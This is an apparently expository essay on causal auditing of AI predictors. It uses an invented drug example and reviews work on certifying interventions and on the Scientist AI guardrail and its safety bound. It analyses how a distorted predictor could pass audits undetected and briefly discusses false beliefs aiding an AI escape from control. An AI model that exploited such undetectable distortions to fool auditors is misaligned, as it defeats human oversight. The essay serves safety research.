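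Sachs and colleagues prove that the resulting list is complete if the hidden common causes don't overlap, so that no chain of them links one variable to another. The proof assumes that every combination of recorded values has a positive probability. It doesn't cover a diagram in which three variables have no arrows between them and each pair has its own hidden common cause. Some data can still refute this diagram, which can't produce, for example, three fair coins that always land the same way up.

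The table below lists four diagrams that people might propose for the drug example and the answers they would lead to.

| Assumption | Survival if everyone is treated | Result of testing it on the files |
|---|---|---|
| Only the drug links hypertension with survival, and there are no hidden common causes | 0.741 | refuted |
| Hypertension is an instrument | 0.900 to 0.902 | passes, though it is false |
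| Treatment shares no hidden cause with hypertension or survival | 0.25 | no test is possible |
| Any two variables may share hidden causes | 0.215 to 0.925 | no test is possible |

The auditor can't choose between the last three by how well they fit, because all of them fit perfectly.

### What has to come from outside the data

Yang and Bareinboim say that, in general, diagrams with stronger assumptions answer more queries but are harder to refute. Adjustment assumes that, within each hypertension group, survival under an order to treat equals survival among the treated. The files contain only survival among the treated, so testing the assumption directly requires an experiment. Without one, the auditor needs some other reason to believe it.

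Some researchers try to learn the diagram from the data by assuming *faithfulness*, meaning that variables are independent only when missing arrows make them so, and never because different influences happen to cancel. Bareinboim and colleagues write that this can often recover fragments of a diagram. But we can't confirm faithfulness from the data either. In one of the earlier coin-flip SCMs, the treatment raised the recovery rate, yet treatment and recovery were exactly independent in the records. Faithfulness also wouldn't help with the drug, because no two of the three variables are independent, whether or not we take the third into account, so we have no reason from the files to remove any arrow.

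The directions of the arrows are usually the easiest part to justify. Dates in the files can show that hypertension came before the prescription and the prescription before the outcome, and later events don't affect earlier ones. Justifying a missing arrow between an earlier and a later variable requires knowledge of how the system works. For example, laboratory research might show that a drug acts only through one protein, which would support using the front-door formula.

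Hidden common causes are harder to rule out, and in the drug example the choice between 0.25 and 0.854 depends on whether there are any. The answer of 0.854 is right only if doctors picked out patients whom the drug would fail to save, so an auditor could ask what the doctors knew. If they saw only a blood pressure reading, and departed from their usual rule only because of clerical errors or an empty pharmacy shelf, they had no way to select such patients. If they also examined each patient and used their own judgement, a hidden common cause is a real possibility, and the auditor would have to leave the answer open.

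## What do experiments settle, and what do they leave open?

If the auditor can't rule out a hidden common cause, a randomised trial can settle what the drug does. Suppose a lottery gives the drug to 1,000 patients and withholds it from another 1,000. About 250 of the treated patients and about 400 of the untreated patients will live. Resistance does not influence the lottery, so these results directly estimate survival under do(X=1) and do(X=0), each with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

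The trial also determines q, the share of the untreated patients who would survive if they took the drug. Its value is 0.049, but the predictor that output 0.854 used 0.9. Even a very small trial would show that this predictor is wrong, because it predicts that about 17 out of 20 treated patients will live, when only about 5 will.

The trial gives no direct evidence about interventions that nobody ran. In the true SCM, inducing hypertension in everyone leads to a survival rate of 0.265. A rival SCM can assign different outcomes to patients who have hypertension only because someone induced it. Neither the files nor the trial include such patients, so the rival fits both. Patients who naturally have hypertension and survive make up 0.230 of the total. The 76% who don't naturally have it could all live or all die if it were induced. Survival could therefore be anywhere from 0.230 to 0.993,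 and a predictor could be exactly right about the drug but wrong by up to 73 percentage points about hypertension. Narrowing that range requires another experiment or a further assumption about how hypertension affects health.

### A limit that more records can't remove

Nobody can run every intervention, so an auditor would like to draw conclusions about the rest from a few experiments. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, work out when this is possible. They assume that the auditor already knows which variables affect which and that there are no hidden common causes. The records are still inconclusive because some combinations of values never occur in them.

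Their example is a neural network that classifies images of three handwritten digits. The first digit, the pointer, selects the left of the other two digits if it is small (0 to 4) and the right one if it is large (5 to 9). The correct label is whether the selected digit is large. In the simplest version, every digit is red or green, and in all the images that the auditor sees, large digits are red and small ones are green. A network can then label all these images correctly using either shape or colour.

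The networks in this version reduce each digit separately to a single yes-or-no value, which we can call a unit. A unit could respond to its digit in four ways, and the auditor's images don't distinguish them.

| What the unit responds to | Small, green | Small, red | Large, green | Large, red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | no | no | yes | yes |
| Colour | no | yes | no | yes |
| Both together | no | no | no | yes |
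| Either one | no | yes | yes | yes |

Only the first and last columns of answers appear in the images. Each of the three digits has four possibilities, so 64 candidate models fit the records perfectly.

Suppose the auditor has to pick one candidate using only the records. The candidate's *interventional risk* is the share of permitted interventions whose results it predicts wrongly. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that, whatever method the auditor uses, the worst-case expected risk is at least half the largest disagreement between two candidates that fit the records.

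To prove this, suppose two candidates disagree about a share δ of the interventions. The records are the same whichever candidate is true, so the method picks in the same way in both cases. For each intervention on which the candidates disagree, any pick is wrong in at least one case. The risks in the two cases therefore add up to at least δ, so one of them must be at least δ/2. The same reasoning explains why an undetectable distortion in the drug example could be at least half as large as the range.

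In the simple version of the image task, an auditor who relied on the records could be wrong about as many as 36% of the edits that change the size or colour of digits in up to two places, no matter how many images they had.

### Choosing experiments by disagreement

Khanzadeh and colleagues propose a procedure called Interventional Separation Selection (ISS). Every intervention has a cost, which measures how far it departs from what the auditor has observed, and the auditor sets a maximum cost R. The procedure then has four steps:

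1. Keep every candidate model that fits the records.
2. Look for an intervention, costing no more than R, for which at least two remaining candidates predict different results. By default, choose the cheapest.
3. Run it on the real system and discard the candidates that predicted the wrong result.
4. Repeat until no intervention within the cost limit separates any of the remaining candidates.

In the earlier example, where a lamp might follow its switch or a timer, the auditor would flip the switch by hand and discard the wrong candidate.

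When the procedure stops, every remaining candidate correctly predicts the result of every intervention within the limit R, including those nobody ran. This is certain if the auditor's measurements are exact and the true model was among the initial candidates. The auditor never discards the true model, because its predictions are never wrong, and the other remaining candidates are right within the limit because they agree with it there. The auditor can confirm that the procedure has finished without knowing which candidate is true. If the measurements are noisy, the auditor can also keep candidates that fit the records slightly less well, and the guarantee then holds with a chosen probability, such as 99%.

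In the simple image task, 21 edits change up to two features, and the auditor never needed to run more than six of them to certify all 21. Each result is a yes or a no, so six results can distinguish at most 64 possibilities, and no method can guarantee to finish with fewer than six edits.

Finding an intervention on which candidates disagree can be much harder than running it. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that deciding whether two candidates differ on any intervention below a given cost is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. For example, one candidate's output might depend on fifty switches through a complicated logical formula, while the other's output is always 0. They differ only if some setting of the switches makes the formula true, and there are about a million billion settings.

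If each intervention can change only a few variables, a computer can try every intervention, but the certificate would cover only those small ones. If an auditor checks only some of the candidates, even a random sample, and finds no disagreement, that isn't a certificate, because an unchecked candidate might still disagree.

### Testing the procedure on image classifiers

The main experiments use a harder version of the image task, in which colours vary continuously from green to red. Large digits are still close to red and small ones close to green in all the observed images.

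Khanzadeh and colleagues first trained ordinary image-recognition networks on up to 60,000 such images. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. The researchers then edited one digit at a time, by recolouring it or swapping it for a digit of the other size. On 26% of these edits, the networks' outputs disagreed with the labels based on shape. Labels based on colour disagree with the shape-based labels about as often, and the researchers conclude that the networks had learned to use colour.

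Adding more training images of the same kind did not change the disagreement, but including a few with random colours reduced it. When one digit in ten had a random colour, the disagreement fell to 3% with 60,000 images. When only one in a hundred did, it was still 13%.

To test ISS, the researchers built 18 networks with a separate unit for each digit, and audited each network on ten images. The auditor had 3,000 observed images, with their unit values and outputs. The researchers trained nine networks on the task with varying amounts of random colour. In six others, they taught each unit a known mixture of shape and colour, so they knew the right answer in advance. The last three had a hidden flaw that the auditor's candidates didn't allow for.

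For the 15 networks without the flaw, the auditor needed an average of 13.6 of the roughly 212 possible edits per image to certify all recolourings up to half the scale from green to red. With the limit doubled, it needed 37.6 of about 757. A certificate allowed an error of up to 0.05 in the network's output probability.

The researchers could check each certificate by running every edit it covered. The true model was among the candidates for 96% of the images, and every certificate for those images was correct across 1,728 runs with various settings. For the other 4%, the true model was missing because some digit was more unusual than the auditor's records suggested, and 12% of the certificates for those images were wrong.

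The three flawed networks show how a certificate can fail without warning. Each had a unit that appeared to read the pointer digit, and in all the candidates this unit determined which of the other two digits counted. The network actually read the pointer through a separate route and did not use the unit. Both routes gave the same result on every observed image.

The certificates were correct when the auditor only edited images, because one of the candidates still described how the network responded to edits. When certificates also covered interventions inside the network, such as setting the pointer's unit to a chosen value, 97% of the audits with the larger cost limit ended in a false certificate. All the candidates predicted that setting the unit could change which digit counted, but it had no effect. ISS only runs interventions on which the candidates disagree, so the auditor never tested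 this shared prediction.

Testing some interventions at random can reveal such a mistake. Twenty random interventions, run after the procedure had finished, refuted 69% of the false certificates. Errors that affect fewer interventions take many more tests to find. By Khanzadeh and colleagues' formula, a 95% chance of catching a candidate that is wrong on 1% of interventions takes about 300 random tests, and one that is wrong on one intervention in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

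These classifiers were also unusually easy to audit. The researchers knew the causal structure, and they say they did not evaluate how the procedure handles hidden common causes, the main difficulty in the drug example. They could also run the same image through the same network repeatedly, changing one thing each time. Nobody can treat a patient and then go back and withhold the drug from the same patient in the same condition.

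### What trials reveal about individual patients

For the same reason, even perfect trials can leave counterfactual questions open. As the earlier coin-flip treatments showed, two SCMs can imply the same results for every experiment but differ on what would have happened to each patient under a different treatment. Trial results do limit how much such models can differ.

Consider the share of patients who would live with the drug and die without it. This is called the *probability of necessity and sufficiency* (PNS), because for these patients the drug is both enough to save them and the only thing that would. In the true SCM it is 0.075. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) notes that experiments cannot identify this quantity without extra assumptions. In 2000, Jin Tian and Judea Pearl published bounds on it. If the only evidence is a trial, they are

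max(0, P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) − P(Y=1 | do(X=0))) ≤ PNS ≤ min(P(Y=1 | do(X=1)), P(Y=0 | do(X=0))).

The upper bound holds because the drug can't save more people than would live with it, or more than would die without it. The lower bound holds because any rise in survival must come from people whom the drug saves. The trial gives survival rates of 0.25 with the drug and 0.40 without it, so the PNS is between 0 and 0.25. The share of patients whom the drug would kill is 0.15 higher than the PNS, because the drug lowers overall survival by 0.15. The trial therefore shows that the drug would kill at least 15% of patients, but not whether it would save anyone.

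Combining the trial with the hospital's files narrows the range for the PNS. When doctors choose who gets the drug, 44.2% of patients live, compared with 40% if nobody gets it. The drug must therefore save at least 4.2% of patients, so the PNS is at least 0.042.

For the upper bound, we add up the patients whom the drug might save. Of all patients, 0.29 took the drug and 0.173 took it but would have lived without it, so 0.117 took it and would have died without it. Similarly, 0.25 would live if everyone took it and 0.215 took it and lived, so only 0.035 didn't take it but would have lived if they had. The PNS is therefore at most 0.117 + 0.035 = 0.152.

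| Evidence | Share whom the drug would save | Share whom the drug would kill |
|---|---|---|
| Trial alone | 0 to 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.40 |
| Trial and hospital files | 0.042 to 0.152 | 0.192 to 0.302 |
| Trial that also records hypertension | 0.071 to 0.084 | 0.221 to 0.234 |
| True value | 0.075 | 0.225 |

Recording hypertension in the trial helps a great deal in working out how many patients the drug saves, because the two groups respond differently. All patients with hypertension survive if they take the drug, and 70% survive without it, so the drug saves exactly 30% of them. Hardly any patients without hypertension would survive if they took the drug, so it can't save many of them.

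A predictor that gave 0.15 for the PNS, twice the true value, would pass a check against the trial and the files but fail once the auditor looked at hypertension. Combined with the files, the trial also rules out some very large counterfactual errors. The rival SCM implied that the drug would have saved 90% of the patients who went untreated and died, but the data show that it would have saved at most 7.2% of them (0.035 / 0.483).

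Some researchers get an exact answer by assuming that a treatment never harms anyone (*monotonicity*), which makes the PNS equal to the average effect. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) treats this as an assumption that people must justify from subject knowledge, since no trial can measure how many people would live without a treatment and die with it. The invented drug's trial refutes monotonicity, because survival fell, which couldn't happen if the drug harmed nobody. The opposite assumption, that the drug never saves anyone, fits the trial's overall survival rates. To refute it, the auditor needs either the hospital's files or a trial that also records hypertension.

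### Counterfactual questions that experiments can answer

Experiments can answer some counterfactual questions directly. Suppose that before the lottery, each doctor writes down whether they would prescribe the drug, and the lottery then decides whether the patient gets it. Among the patients whose doctors chose the drug but who didn't receive it, 59.7% will live. Earlier, we had to calculate this figure by combining a trial with the files, but here the auditor can count the survivors. The same trial also directly measures q, the survival rate among patients who got the drug but whose doctors would have left them untreated.

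Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, work out which counterfactual questions researchers can answer by sampling in this way. They assume that each patient, or other unit, can go through each causal process only once, so a patient's body can respond to the drug or to its absence, but not both.

They also describe a more flexible kind of experiment, *counterfactual randomisation*, which changes the value that one of a variable's effects receives while the others still receive the original. For example, suppose an AI system issues speeding tickets from traffic footage, and auditors suspect that it penalises red cars. A car's colour might also affect its speed, if other drivers react to it. The auditors can recolour the car in the footage, which changes the colour the system receives but not the car's speed.

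We can tell whether an experiment can sample the answer to a question by tracing back everything that the outcomes in the question depend on. If the same variable would have to respond to two different conditions, no experiment can sample the answer. Otherwise an experiment can, provided researchers can separately change the value that each effect receives from its cause. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) fails this test because it requires each patient's outcome both with and without the drug. The question of whether an untreated patient who died would have lived with the drug fails for the same reason. The question about patients whose doctors chose the drug passes because it involves the doctor's choice and only one outcome.

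In another of their examples, a college uses one model to screen applicants for admission and another for scholarships, and wants to know whether race affects the combination of decisions. It can send the two models copies of the same application with different names, and so sample how one model responds to one apparent race and the other model to another. Raghavan and Bareinboim simulated training such models with different fairness measures. About half of 1,000 simulated classifiers still showed discrimination above a 5% threshold when training used only ordinary interventional measures. Nearly all met the threshold when training used the counterfactual measure.

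The method requires a causal diagram, and many settings don't allow the changes it needs. A doctor's stated choice might also differ from what they would actually have prescribed. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) treats the ability to run such experiments as a separate capability, beyond observing a system and randomising a treatment. In a follow-up, *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) study which other counterfactual answers become identified, or at least bounded, once researchers have such samples.

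### Interventions that nobody can run

Bareinboim and colleagues acknowledge that people's ability to experiment is often "modest at best". This is a serious problem for a guardrail, because the actions whose effects matter most may be too dangerous or too large to test, or their effects may be too rare.

Out of every 100 patients who get the drug in the trial, 75 die, compared with about 56 under the doctors' usual choices. A trial with 20 treated patients would be enough to show that the answer of 0.854 is false, but about four more of them would die than under the usual choices. Even one test of an action that could disable a city's hospitals would be unacceptable, and if a guardrail blocks the action, nobody learns what it would have done.

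Engineers can test a software patch on a copy of the system first. This removes most of the danger, but only if the copy resembles the real system in everything that affects the damage. Tests are also poor at detecting rare failures. If a patch causes a disaster once in 10,000 deployments, 300 tests would quite likely all succeed.

Some actions are too large to test in a controlled experiment because there is only one system to act on. A government that replaces the national payment system can't keep the old one in a second copy of the economy for comparison. It could try the new system in a few towns, but it wouldn't see the problems that appear only when everyone uses it.

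Research on choosing experiments makes such cost limits explicit. *Optimal Experiments* can assign an infinite cost to an experiment that nobody can conduct, so that the search considers only feasible ones. These may narrow the range of answers but won't always identify a single one. In Khanzadeh and colleagues' procedure, a certificate applies only within the cost limit. They prove that if two candidates disagree within the limit, any method that certifies correctly up to that limit must incur at least the cost of the least costly experiment that separates the true candidate from the other. If that experiment is dangerous, a better choice of safe experiments can't replace it.

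Inspection can sometimes replace an experiment. Suppose a hospital has power as long as at least one of ten supply lines or a backup generator is working. All ten lines are working, and an auditor wants to know whether the generator is running too. An experiment would have to cut all ten lines at once, since cutting nine would leave the lights on either way, but the auditor could simply look at the generator. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which checking one background fact replaces an intervention on any number of variables. This works because the candidate models differ only on a fact that someone can check. If they all had the generator running but differed on whether it could power the whole hospital, the auditor would need a load test or an engineer's knowledge of the generator.

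## Does training towards a Bayesian posterior prevent undetectable distortion?

When nobody can check a causal answer by running an experiment or inspecting a fact, an auditor might still trust the answer because of how developers trained the predictor. Bengio and colleagues make such an argument for Scientist AI. They describe a training target that contains one correct answer to every query, including queries that no data can settle, and argue that training towards it is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

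### How the training is meant to work

The target starts from a *prior*, which gives every causal model a nonzero probability before any data come in. Here a causal model is a computer program that specifies an SCM, and its variables are statements in ordinary language, such as whether it will rain in Montreal on a certain day. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving shorter programs more probability. Bayes' rule then multiplies each model's prior probability by the probability that the model gave to the dataset. The results, rescaled to add up to 1, are the *posterior*. To answer a query, we average the answers of all the models, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

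Developers fix the dataset before training and separate facts from claims in it. Direct measurements, program outputs and proofs go in as facts, and everything else goes in as a record that somebody said something. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the internet filling up with text that says the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on that text would tend to repeat the claim, whereas Scientist AI would only learn more about the people who make it. The predictor has to judge separately, from all the evidence, whether the claim is true.

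The predictor is a neural network that starts from random settings. Its training objective, J, is zero if the network's answer to every query matches the posterior, and positive otherwise. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior over so many models, so the network can only approximate it.

Training must also never reward an answer for its effects. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer on Brazil's World Cup team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. (LawZero is a nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI.) Records of what happened after the predictor gave an answer can be used only as data for a new round of training. Only the guardrail, which follows explicit rules, may make decisions about consequences.

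### An open query can still have one honest answer

According to the causal hierarchy theorem, the hospital's files do not determine survival under do(X=1). The posterior still gives a definite answer because it averages over all the models that fit the files, weighted by the prior. Suppose that average is 0.31. A predictor that answers 0.854 then differs from its target, so J is above zero and training should correct it. If this works, it matters much less that an auditor could not have caught the distortion.

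The reply is right that an open query can have exactly one honest answer. Without one, we could not define a distortion on such a query. However, Bengio and colleagues do not discuss identification in their arguments for accuracy and safety. They come closest when they remark that data cannot distinguish some SCMs, such as one in which an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds and one in which the reverse holds. Fornasiere and colleagues add in a footnote that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, the system averages across both.

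Neither work goes on to calculate the weights in that average, but for the drug example this takes only one line of Bayes' rule:

P(original | files) / P(rival | files) = [P(original) / P(rival)] × [P(files | original) / P(files | rival)].

The original SCM and the rival that gives 0.854 assign the same probability to any set of files, so the last ratio is exactly 1. Even after ten million files, the odds between the two SCMs are the same as in the prior. The table shows the honest answer for three priors that include only these two SCMs. Survival without the drug is 0.40 in both SCMs.

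| Prior odds, original to rival | Honest answer for survival if everyone is treated | Odds of death, compared with treating no one |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 0.31 | 1.5 times as high |
| 1 to 1 | 0.55 | about half |
| 1 to 9 | 0.79 | about a sixth |

All three predictors are honest, and their answers would never converge, however many more files of the same kind they were given. If the rival's prior probability is above about 25%, an honest predictor would report to the guardrail that treating everyone saves lives.

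A prior can cover more than two SCMs. It could treat every value of q, the share of untreated patients who would survive with the drug, as equally likely whatever the rates in the files. Under that prior, the files provide no evidence about q, so its average would still be 0.5 after training, and the honest answer would be 0.215 + 0.71 × 0.5 = 0.57. A more complicated prior could link q to the recorded rates. The files would then shift the estimate of q, but only in the way that the prior specified in advance.

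### Does preferring simple models help?

A preference for short programs helps against this particular rival, because its equations include an extra background factor and a special case for patients whom the doctors would not have treated. If the special case makes the program ten bits longer, and each extra bit halves the prior probability, the prior odds are 1,024 to 1 against it and the honest answer is just over 0.25.

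Other rival models have programs no longer than the true model's. In the earlier example of exercise, sleep and mood, one SCM runs from exercise to mood and the other from mood to exercise, with the same equations in reverse order. Their programs have the same length, so a preference for short programs would leave the odds at about 1 to 1. The honest answer for the share of people in a good mood if everyone exercised would then be 0.66, halfway between the two models' answers of 0.82 and 0.50. However, Bengio and colleagues exclude any causal model in which an effect comes before its cause, so dates in the records would rule out one of the two models.

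A simplicity prior can also favour the wrong model. Suppose the hospital had never recorded hypertension, and its files contained only treatment and survival. The shortest SCM that fits them would probably have no hidden common cause and would have the drug raise survival from 0.320 to 0.741. An honest predictor with that prior would put survival under do(X=1) at 0.741, and the guardrail would let the official give everyone a drug that kills more people than it saves. With hypertension in the files, the same prior leads to the correct answer of 0.25, so its performance depends on whether somebody recorded the right variable.

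### An auditor can't look up the target

Every value between 0.215 and 0.925 is the honest answer under some prior. A predictor that outputs 0.79 could be a badly distorted version of the predictor with prior odds of 9 to 1, or an honest predictor with prior odds of 1 to 9. To tell which, an auditor would need to know the prior and calculate the posterior. This is easy with two SCMs and three variables but impossible over programs of unlimited length that describe the whole world, and Bengio and colleagues accept that the posterior is generally intractable.

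Asking the predictor about its own beliefs wouldn't settle the question either. The auditor could ask how likely it is that most of the patients whom doctors leave untreated would survive if they took the drug. A predictor that takes its answers from the rival SCM would assign this a very high probability, which is consistent with its answer of 0.854. Its statements about the posterior could also be false. Bengio and colleagues correctly point out that a statement such as "the posterior probability of survival is below 0.4" is a mathematical claim that is definitely true or false given the prior and the dataset, but the auditor can check it only by calculating the posterior, which nobody can do.

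### What training can measure

Like the auditor, developers don't have the posterior's answers, so they can't compute J by comparing the predictor's answers with them. They need another quantity that they can calculate and that is lowest when the predictor matches the posterior. LawZero writes that the training signal is "entirely determined" by how well the predictor's probabilities match the fixed dataset. Taken literally, this means the original SCM and its rival would get the same score, so training wouldn't favor either one.

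The formal requirement on J is stricter, because the predictor must also respect the prior. Bengio and colleagues do not commit to a formula, but one standard objective with the right minimum adds the misfit between the predictor's beliefs and the data to the distance between its beliefs and the prior. Both terms use natural logarithms of probabilities. With prior odds of 9 to 1, we can compare the penalty for an error on a question that the files answer with the penalty for an error on one that they leave open.

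| Error | Cost with 10,000 files | Cost with 1,000,000 files |
|---|---|---|
| Survival among the treated given as 0.60 instead of 0.741 | 128 | 12,800 |
| Survival if everyone is treated given as 0.854 instead of 0.31 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The penalty for an error of 14 percentage points on the recorded question is more than fifty times the penalty for an error of 54 points on the open one, and the gap grows with more data. The open question's penalty of 2.3 comes entirely from the prior, which gave the rival a probability of 0.1 (−ln 0.1 = 2.3). Even a perfect predictor would have a misfit of about 13,200 on the 10,000 files, because nobody can predict each patient's outcome with certainty. The distortion adds less than 0.02% to that.

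So the distortion is penalized, as the reply to the theorem claims, and training that reached the exact minimum would remove it. But real training stops before the exact minimum, and a penalty this small can easily be lost among other errors. The penalty also exists only if developers can calculate the prior's contribution. For two short programs, they can do this by comparing the programs' lengths. A large neural network doesn't contain a list of causal models with a weight on each, so developers would first have to extract its beliefs about them.

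One construction that Bengio and colleagues suggest splits the training objective in two. The first part trains the predictor's explanations to fit the dataset. The second trains its answers about future consequences to agree with those explanations, and a technical device stops errors in the answers from changing the explanations. This keeps the consequences of an answer from influencing the predictor's account of the past. But if the explanations come from the rival SCM, the answer that agrees with them is 0.854, and the second part would penalise the true answer of 0.25.

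They also require that a minimum share of training go to questions about harm, including every question the guardrail will use. This prevents developers from neglecting such questions, but it does not supply the right answers. Bengio and colleagues suggest generating training questions about interventions from causal models the system itself has sampled. The predictor would then learn to agree with those models, which amounts to a coherence check. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (July 2026) says that the objective "directly penalizes" the miscalibration that serious harm would require. This is a fair description for errors about recorded events, but for errors on open queries the penalty depends on how well developers can enforce the prior.

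### Is caution enough?

Bengio and colleagues also want the predictor to be *epistemically cautious*, meaning that it should not be confident when the posterior isn't. They choose a number ρ between 0 and 1 and count an answer as a failure in two cases:

- The predictor's answer is above 1 − ρ/2, but the posterior's is below 1 − ρ.
- The predictor's answer is below ρ/2, but the posterior's is above ρ.

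They prove that the share of deployment queries with such failures approaches zero as training continues. The proof assumes that the predictor's answers converge to the posterior's on nearly all of those queries, so it gives no independent reason to expect convergence on the open ones. Since the result concerns only the share of failures, it also allows lasting failures on rare queries, and questions about unusual and dangerous actions may well be rare.

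The definition is good at catching missed warnings about unlikely disasters. If the posterior probability of a disaster is 2% and the predictor gives 0.1%, that is a failure at ρ = 0.01. The definition is weaker for probabilities in the middle of the range. Suppose the posterior probability of survival under do(X=1) is 0.25. A distorted answer of 0.854 is a failure at ρ = 0.3 but not at ρ = 0.1, where only answers above 0.95 or below 0.05 count as confident. An answer of 0.60 is not a failure at any ρ, yet it is high enough to make the drug look better than no drug.

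Even an honest predictor's uncertainty doesn't always make the guardrail more careful. Bengio and colleagues argue that if the data leave a harmful mechanism uncertain, the posterior reflects this and raises the estimate of harm. Their argument holds for a software patch on a system that rarely fails. Suppose the probability of serious damage is 0.001 if nobody deploys the patch. Under one theory, with a weight of 0.9, the patch makes no difference, and under another, with a weight of 0.1, it does serious damage half the time. The weighted average is 0.051, over fifty times the risk without the patch, so the guardrail blocks it.

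For the drug, uncertainty has the opposite effect. Without treatment, 60% of patients die. A predictor with a flat prior on q puts the risk of death under do(X=1) at 43%, so its uncertainty about q makes the drug look like an improvement. A single probability doesn't show whether it comes from strong evidence or from none. A guardrail that received only this average would approve the drug, but if it also received the range of possible survival rates under treatment, from 0.215 to 0.925, it could withhold approval until a trial.

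### Experiments in the dataset

All of this assumes purely observational data, but the planned dataset would contain more. Bengio and colleagues want it to include observations from medical studies and replicated experimental measurements. The objection that no amount of passive data can reveal causes therefore applies to only part of the proposal. The dataset would also contain a great deal of human writing about causes, much of it correct.

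Even a small experiment can overwhelm the prior. Suppose a lottery gives the drug to 20 patients and 5 of them live. That result is about 98 million times as probable under the original SCM as under the rival. Someone who initially thought the rival nine times as likely would still become almost certain it was false. The honest answer would then be 0.25 under any of the priors in the earlier table.

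The trial is stronger evidence if its measurements enter the dataset as facts rather than as claims. If they go in as facts, the full factor of 98 million applies. If the dataset records only that a journal reported 5 survivors out of 20, the predictor has to allow for a false report. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the report is worthless, meaning that it was equally likely to give any number of survivors. The factor then falls to about 82. That is still strong evidence, and reports from independent groups would multiply it, but a single paper could not convince someone who began with a strong belief in the rival.

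Two other requirements concern evidence, but neither guarantees enough of it. One is that the dataset must be *informative*, meaning that as it grows, it must eventually reveal as much about the true causal model as all the observable variables together could. Under prior odds of 9 to 1, learning which of the two SCMs is true would provide 0.47 bits of information. If the only observable variables are those in the hospital's files, they provide none of this information, so a dataset can meet the requirement without showing which SCM is true. If somebody might run a trial, its results are observable too, and the dataset must eventually reflect them, but that could be long after the guardrail has to decide.

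The other requirement is that every future variable follow the same mechanism as some past variable. This rules out a drug that starts working differently tomorrow, and it lets the predictor apply an old trial to new patients. It does not rule out the rival SCM, whose equation for survival is the same in the past and the future. That equation's special case has never come up because no doctor was ever overruled, and the requirement adds no evidence about what nobody has tried.

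The guardrail often has to answer questions of that kind. Before it releases an answer, it has to estimate what would happen if it released that answer rather than none, and a new system has no records of either. Fornasiere and colleagues write that accurate evaluation of such questions "remains an open problem". Bengio and colleagues suggest building small artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset. This would give the predictor experimental evidence about its influence, though developers would have to assume that influence in a toy setting resembles influence in the world.

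### The bound on dangerous predictors

The safety theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor at any stage, without requiring the predictor to be exactly right. Designers choose a harmful event and the largest acceptable increase in its log-odds. A predictor is *dangerous* if using it with the guardrail would raise the event's log-odds by more than that amount, compared with a system that never answers.

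The theorem then sorts all possible predictors into narrow bands with nearly the same loss, meaning nearly the same value of J. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, when the network's settings are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. The bound is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

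Within each band, the share of dangerous predictors can't exceed C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands can't either, which proves the result. If at most one predictor in a billion starts out dangerous in any band, and training multiplies this share by at most 1,000, the final probability is at most one in a million. If one in a hundred starts out dangerous, the same factor gives a bound of 10, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

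The argument therefore depends on how small C_bad and R_shell are, and Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can directly compute either. They argue that C_bad should be small because training receives no signal about consequences that could guide it towards dangerous predictors. They argue that R_shell should be small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Their example is a chatbot that slowly damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 risky replies to each. The guardrail would have to wrongly approve all 10,000 replies. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 10^−20,000. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) makes the same point with Go. If one move in a hundred is good enough and a player needs a hundred such moves, random play wins with a probability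 of 10^−200.

The definition of danger uses the posterior to measure how much a predictor raises the log-odds of harm, so it can miss harm that the posterior underestimates. Suppose again that hypertension is missing from the files and the posterior's answer for survival under do(X=1) is 0.741. A predictor that gets everyone treated then counts as safe, because the posterior predicts fewer deaths. The theorem is about predictors that depart from the posterior, and it doesn't protect anyone when the posterior is wrong. LawZero acknowledges that the argument does not cover one-off honest mistakes. Bengio and colleagues also have to assume that the guardrail would be safe if it used the exact posterior, since many releases that each carry a little risk could together carry a large one.

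### Are coordinated errors on open queries rare?

The figure of 10^−20,000 relies on independent errors. Bengio and colleagues say that it is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't need independence. But they still need coordinated errors to be rare, and a few calculations that they don't make suggest that such errors may not be rare on open queries.

Suppose the hospital asks the guardrail, one at a time, about 10,000 patients whose doctors would all have left them untreated. Every answer depends on q, so a predictor that has 0.9 for q instead of 0.049 gets all 10,000 wrong in the same direction because of that single mistake. If one predictor in a hundred has this belief, one in a hundred makes all 10,000 errors. Coherence makes such repeated errors more likely because it requires similar answers for similar patients, and so does the requirement that past and future variables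 share mechanisms. Both requirements spread a false belief as effectively as they help an accurate predictor generalise.

The mistaken belief doesn't have to be unusual either. If training left q wherever the random start had put it, and all values from 0 to 1 were equally likely, 74% of predictors would put survival under do(X=1) above 0.40. A guardrail that used any of them would let the official treat everyone. That figure applies to a single decision about a drug, not to the share of predictors that would help an AI system escape human control. Such an escape plan involves many mechanisms, and the predictor would need convenient false beliefs about several of them. How likely this is depends on the number of separate false beliefs, though, which could be far smaller than the number of wrong answers.

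An appendix to the safety paper gives a more careful version of the rarity argument and shows where it could fail. The appendix treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with one dimension for each query. Suppose there are a million queries, 10,000 of them matter for some harm, and a predictor is dangerous if at least 5% of its total squared error falls on those 10,000. If all directions are equally likely, about 1% of the squared error will fall there, and the share of dangerous predictors is below 10^−8,900.

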